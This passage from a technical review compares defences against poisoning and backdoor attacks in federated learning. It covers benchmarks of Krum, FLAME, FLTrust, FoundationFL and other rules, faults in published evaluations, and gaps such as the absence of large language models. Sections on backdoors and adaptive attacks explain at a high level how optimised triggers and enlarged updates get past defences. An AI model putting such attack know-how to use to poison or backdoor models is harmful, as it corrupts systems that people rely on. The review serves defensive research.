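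Two of them later helped test the argument on a larger system. *Decoding FL Defenses*, by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, describes training a small language model on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The server sampled 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds, and the attackers used the 2019 method of Fang, Cao and colleagues. With 20% of users malicious, the attack did serious damage, but an attacker would have needed to control more than 60,000 devices. With fewer than 2% malicious, it had no effect, even on plain averaging. The 2022 study, however, had found some damage to plain averaging with 0.01% of users malicious on other datasets, including CIFAR-10.

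Plain averaging is still unsafe. A single huge update is enough to control a plain average, whereas Fang, Cao and colleagues designed their attack to get past robust rules. If 1% of users are malicious, about 39% of rounds with 50 users include at least one attacker, which can be enough to plant a backdoor, as tests by Lycklama and colleagues showed. A low number of attackers is therefore a reason to use a length limit, but not to go without any defence.

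The cost argument is also weaker for a small group of hospitals, and against the cheap fake clients that Cao and Gong describe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, object that the 2022 study considered only small numbers of malicious clients, which leaves the effect of larger numbers unclear. In most comparative tests, at least 10% to 20% of clients are malicious, which fits a group of organisations better than a phone application.

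### Fifteen attacks against 17 defences

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also varied how much the clients' data differed and how much the clients trained between uploads, which made 2,040 combinations in all. All clients took part in every round.

The table averages results over these settings. The accuracy columns cover eight model-poisoning attacks, and higher values are better. The success columns cover seven attacks that plant backdoors or change labels, and lower values are better.

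| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
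| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

No defence did best in every setting. FLTrust, which uses clean data held on the server, did best in three settings, but nearly half of the backdoor and label attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan did best against those attacks, but under model poisoning on MNIST they kept less accuracy than plain averaging. FLAME never did best, but it was not very weak in any setting.

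The selection rules worked much less well when clients' data differed. On MNIST, when clients sent one gradient per round, Divide-and-Conquer's average accuracy under model poisoning fell from 95.1% when clients had similar data to 66.1% when their data differed. FLAME's fell from 94.4% to 55.0% and Multi-Krum's from 70.3% to 46.0%, while FLTrust's fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%.

In a separate MNIST test with 50 clients, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from five to 24. Krum's accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35% and FLAME's by about 20%, while FLTrust and Divide-and-Conquer lost about 1%. Krum's theory requires at least 51 clients when 24 are attackers, so it doesn't apply here. FLAME needs a cluster of at least 26 clients, so a cluster free of attackers must include every honest client.

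Divide-and-Conquer's lead may partly reflect the choice of attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of Fang, Cao and colleagues' attack that targets Krum, but they include no attack that targets Divide-and-Conquer. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that attacks targeting Divide-and-Conquer harmed it most. Divide-and-Conquer also took 735 times as long as plain averaging to combine updates, compared with 15 to 53 times for Krum, Bulyan and the median.

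### Tuning attacks and reporting the worst case

ALIE, which keeps poisoned updates within the spread of honest ones, did little damage on CIFAR-10 in this benchmark. Accuracy averaged 70.1% across the defences, compared with 71.2% without an attack. Baruch and colleagues had found severe damage on the same dataset in their original tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the formula that sets the size of the shift, which gave values too small for this task. A defence can therefore appear stronger than it is when the attack has not been tuned to the task.

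*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is a software library that tries a range of strengths for ALIE and the reversed-average attack from *Fall of Empires*, then uses the strength that moves the server's result furthest from the honest average. It scores each defence by its result under the most damaging attack instead of averaging over attacks. In an example with ten honest clients with very different data and two attackers, the trimmed mean did well against the tuned ALIE but badly against two other attacks, a weakness that an average would have partly hidden.

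However, the score uses the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so a model that learned well and then collapsed would still score highly. González and colleagues demonstrate the method on the trimmed mean and do not rank the rules.

### Backdoors when the server samples clients

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors under conditions closer to a phone application. On CIFAR-10, ten of the 100 clients were malicious, data differed between clients, and the server sampled ten clients per round. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. The table shows average backdoor success over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Edge-case attacks use unusual images that honest clients rarely have, while A3FL and IBA compute a trigger to suit the current model.

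| Rule | Fixed pattern | Edge cases | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% |

Krum and Multi-Krum again did well against ordinary backdoors, although Multi-Krum had the advantage of being given the number of malicious updates in each round. Krum was less reliable on characters written by 3,550 real people, 30 of whom were sampled each round. It reduced the success rate of the fixed-pattern attack to 0.2%, but edge-case attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time, slightly more often than under plain averaging.

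Zhang and colleagues found FLAME among the best defences against backdoors, but in this benchmark it did worse than plain averaging against the fixed pattern. Only 4% of the updates it rejected in rounds with attackers were malicious. Random rejection would have given about 15%, since those rounds averaged 1.5 attackers among ten clients. The two benchmarks differ in client sampling, in the stage of training at which the attack starts and in several other settings, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. An operator who samples few clients, with data that differ between them, has reason to be wary of FLAME.

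Multi-Krum rejected 82% of the malicious updates in the IBA attack, but the backdoor still succeeded every time. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates. Such triggers exploit weaknesses the model already has, which removing malicious updates doesn't repair.

Krum also failed when the attackers all sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round. The backdoor then succeeded 75.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8% under the trimmed mean and 0% with a length limit. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another. Krum can select an update from such a distant group only if the group is larger than the server assumed, which suggests that the server had set f too low for that round.

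Neither benchmark includes the backdoor attack that Subramanian and colleagues tailored to Krum, so the good results for Krum apply only to attackers who do not plan for that defence.

### Faults in the original evaluations

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found six common faults in the papers' tests. They then repeated tests of three defences with the faults corrected: the trimmed mean; FLDetector, which removes clients whose updates do not match predictions based on earlier rounds; and FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack.

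| Fault | Share of papers | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Only MNIST, an easy dataset | About 30% | The trimmed mean lost under 1% accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| Similar data at every client | About 50% | With a more realistic uneven split, the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack was 59% instead of 75% |
| Slow training method | About 40% | With faster training, an attack on MNIST cost 2 points instead of 15 |
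| No test with very many clients | 76% | Fewer than 2% malicious users had no effect on the Stack Overflow model |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | An attack fitted to FLDetector escaped detection completely on three of four datasets with faster training, but on only one with slower training |
| No accuracy for individual clients | 96% | Most clients' accuracy under attack was below the overall figure |

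Correcting a fault doesn't always make a defence look worse. Faster training gave attackers fewer rounds to do damage. On MNIST, averaging after longer local training reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, or 96% under attack. The slower method took 2,000 rounds and reached 96%, or 81% under attack.

The result for uneven data comes from Fashion-MNIST and compares two common ways of dividing a dataset. Fang, Cao and colleagues put clients into groups whose members have similar data and about the same number of examples. The more realistic method gives each client a different mix of labels and a different amount of data. Without an attack, the trimmed mean reached similar accuracy on both, 84% and 86%. It was weaker on the more realistic division only under attack, because the honest updates were more scattered and the poisoned ones were harder to distinguish from them.

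Overall accuracy can also hide harm to rare classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class except one. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% on the balanced dataset, but the average accuracy per class was 27%.

None of the three defences in these repeated tests keeps a majority of whole updates from the current round, so the tests provide only indirect evidence about Krum or FLAME. The trimmed mean comes closest, since it also discards extremes and assumes an honest majority.

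Tests of attacks have faults too. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and fixing this made the attack much less effective. Another attack divides its trigger among several clients. Its inventors tested it with all the attackers taking part in the same rounds, but when the server picked clients at random, the attack did worse than one using an ordinary fixed pattern.

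### Adding copies instead of designing new rules

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that older rules are good enough with some help. Their method, FoundationFL, works as follows:

1. For each parameter, the server notes the largest and smallest values that it has received. These form two extreme updates.
2. It measures how far each client's update is from the nearer of the two extremes and picks the update with the greatest distance.
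3. It adds copies of that update, by default half as many as there are clients.
4. It applies the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median to the enlarged set.

In the seven-number example (0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.7 and two values of −5), the extremes are −5 and 1.7, so the server picks 0.8. With three copies of 0.8 added, the trimmed mean is 0.88, compared with 0.97 without them and an honest average of 1.16. Adding copies can therefore make the result worse, but it did much better in experiments. The next table shows error rates on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. One attack targets the trimmed mean and the median, and the other targets Krum.

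| Rule | No attack | Attack on trimmed mean | Attack on Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| FLAME | 7% | 17% | 8% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 27% | 8% |
| FoundationFL with trimmed mean | 5% | 5% | 5% |

On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean had an error rate of 79% under the attack designed for it. FoundationFL reduced this to 25%, close to the 22% of plain averaging without an attack. FoundationFL also did well on four other datasets. On MNIST, its error rate was at most 12% when 45% of clients were malicious. When 50% were malicious, the attack on Krum raised the error rate to 64% for FoundationFL with the trimmed mean and 27% with the median.

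These results show that an old rule with an addition that takes little computation can beat more elaborate ones, but the addition is itself a new selection step. With 100 clients and 50 copies, the selected client's update makes up 51 of the 150 updates that the server combines. When Fang and colleagues used the selected update alone, the error rate under the attack on Krum was 91%, so the server sometimes picks a poisoned update. The median can tolerate this with 20 attackers, because their updates and the copies make up only 70 of the 150, but with 26 attackers they would be a majority.

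An attacker could try to craft poisoned updates that the defence will select. Fang and colleagues assume that attackers know the rule and every client's update but can't see the copies. Such attackers could still calculate the copies, because a fixed formula determines them. All 12 attacks in the tests came from earlier papers, and none targeted this selection step. The proof of convergence doesn't rule out such an attack, because it assumes that the server makes the added updates from clean data.

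The test settings may also favour the method. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Fang and colleagues divided the data by the scheme that Khan and colleagues found easier to defend, although the method also did well in a harder test with only four labels per client. Their test of a production system had 1,000 clients, 200 of them malicious. They cite the 2022 study to dismiss a 50% share of attackers as impractical, but its argument about cost also applies to a 20% share in a large phone network.

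### Switching between defences

Since each rule has weaknesses, a server could keep several and choose among them. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a server for cases where the attack and the number of attackers are unknown. Groups of attackers may use different methods in the same round or change methods later, and one group may send decoys to draw attention away from another.

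Yue and colleagues found that every existing defence they studied failed in some case. Even defences that need no information about attackers often rely on hidden assumptions. A limit on update length, for example, relies on poisoned updates being unusually long. Yue and colleagues also report that choosing adaptively improved average performance and reduced the worst failures.

They also designed an attack called Trapsetter, which leads the server to a model that is close to the original one but performs badly. It did 5% to 15% more damage than other leading attacks and remained effective against the hybrid defence. Switching therefore helps against a mixture of known attacks, but it doesn't solve the problem of harmful updates that look normal. The server also needs a way to tell which defence is working, and if it uses clean data for this, the quality of its choice depends on the quality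 of those data.

### Gaps in the tests

The models in these comparisons are small by current standards. Dao and colleagues' benchmark includes language models for predicting words and judging sentiment, but all its models have fewer than 20 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues used only two image networks. Neither benchmark covers large language models, where the results may not hold because attackers can spread a change over far more parameters.

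Dao and colleagues also assume that the server can read every update, so their results don't apply to systems that protect privacy with secure aggregation. Most of the tests create differences between clients by dividing a public dataset. The handwriting and Stack Overflow data are more realistic because each client's examples come from one person, but the attackers are simulated. None of these studies measures how many clients in a working system are malicious, so the dispute over realistic numbers still depends on estimates of what an attack would cost.
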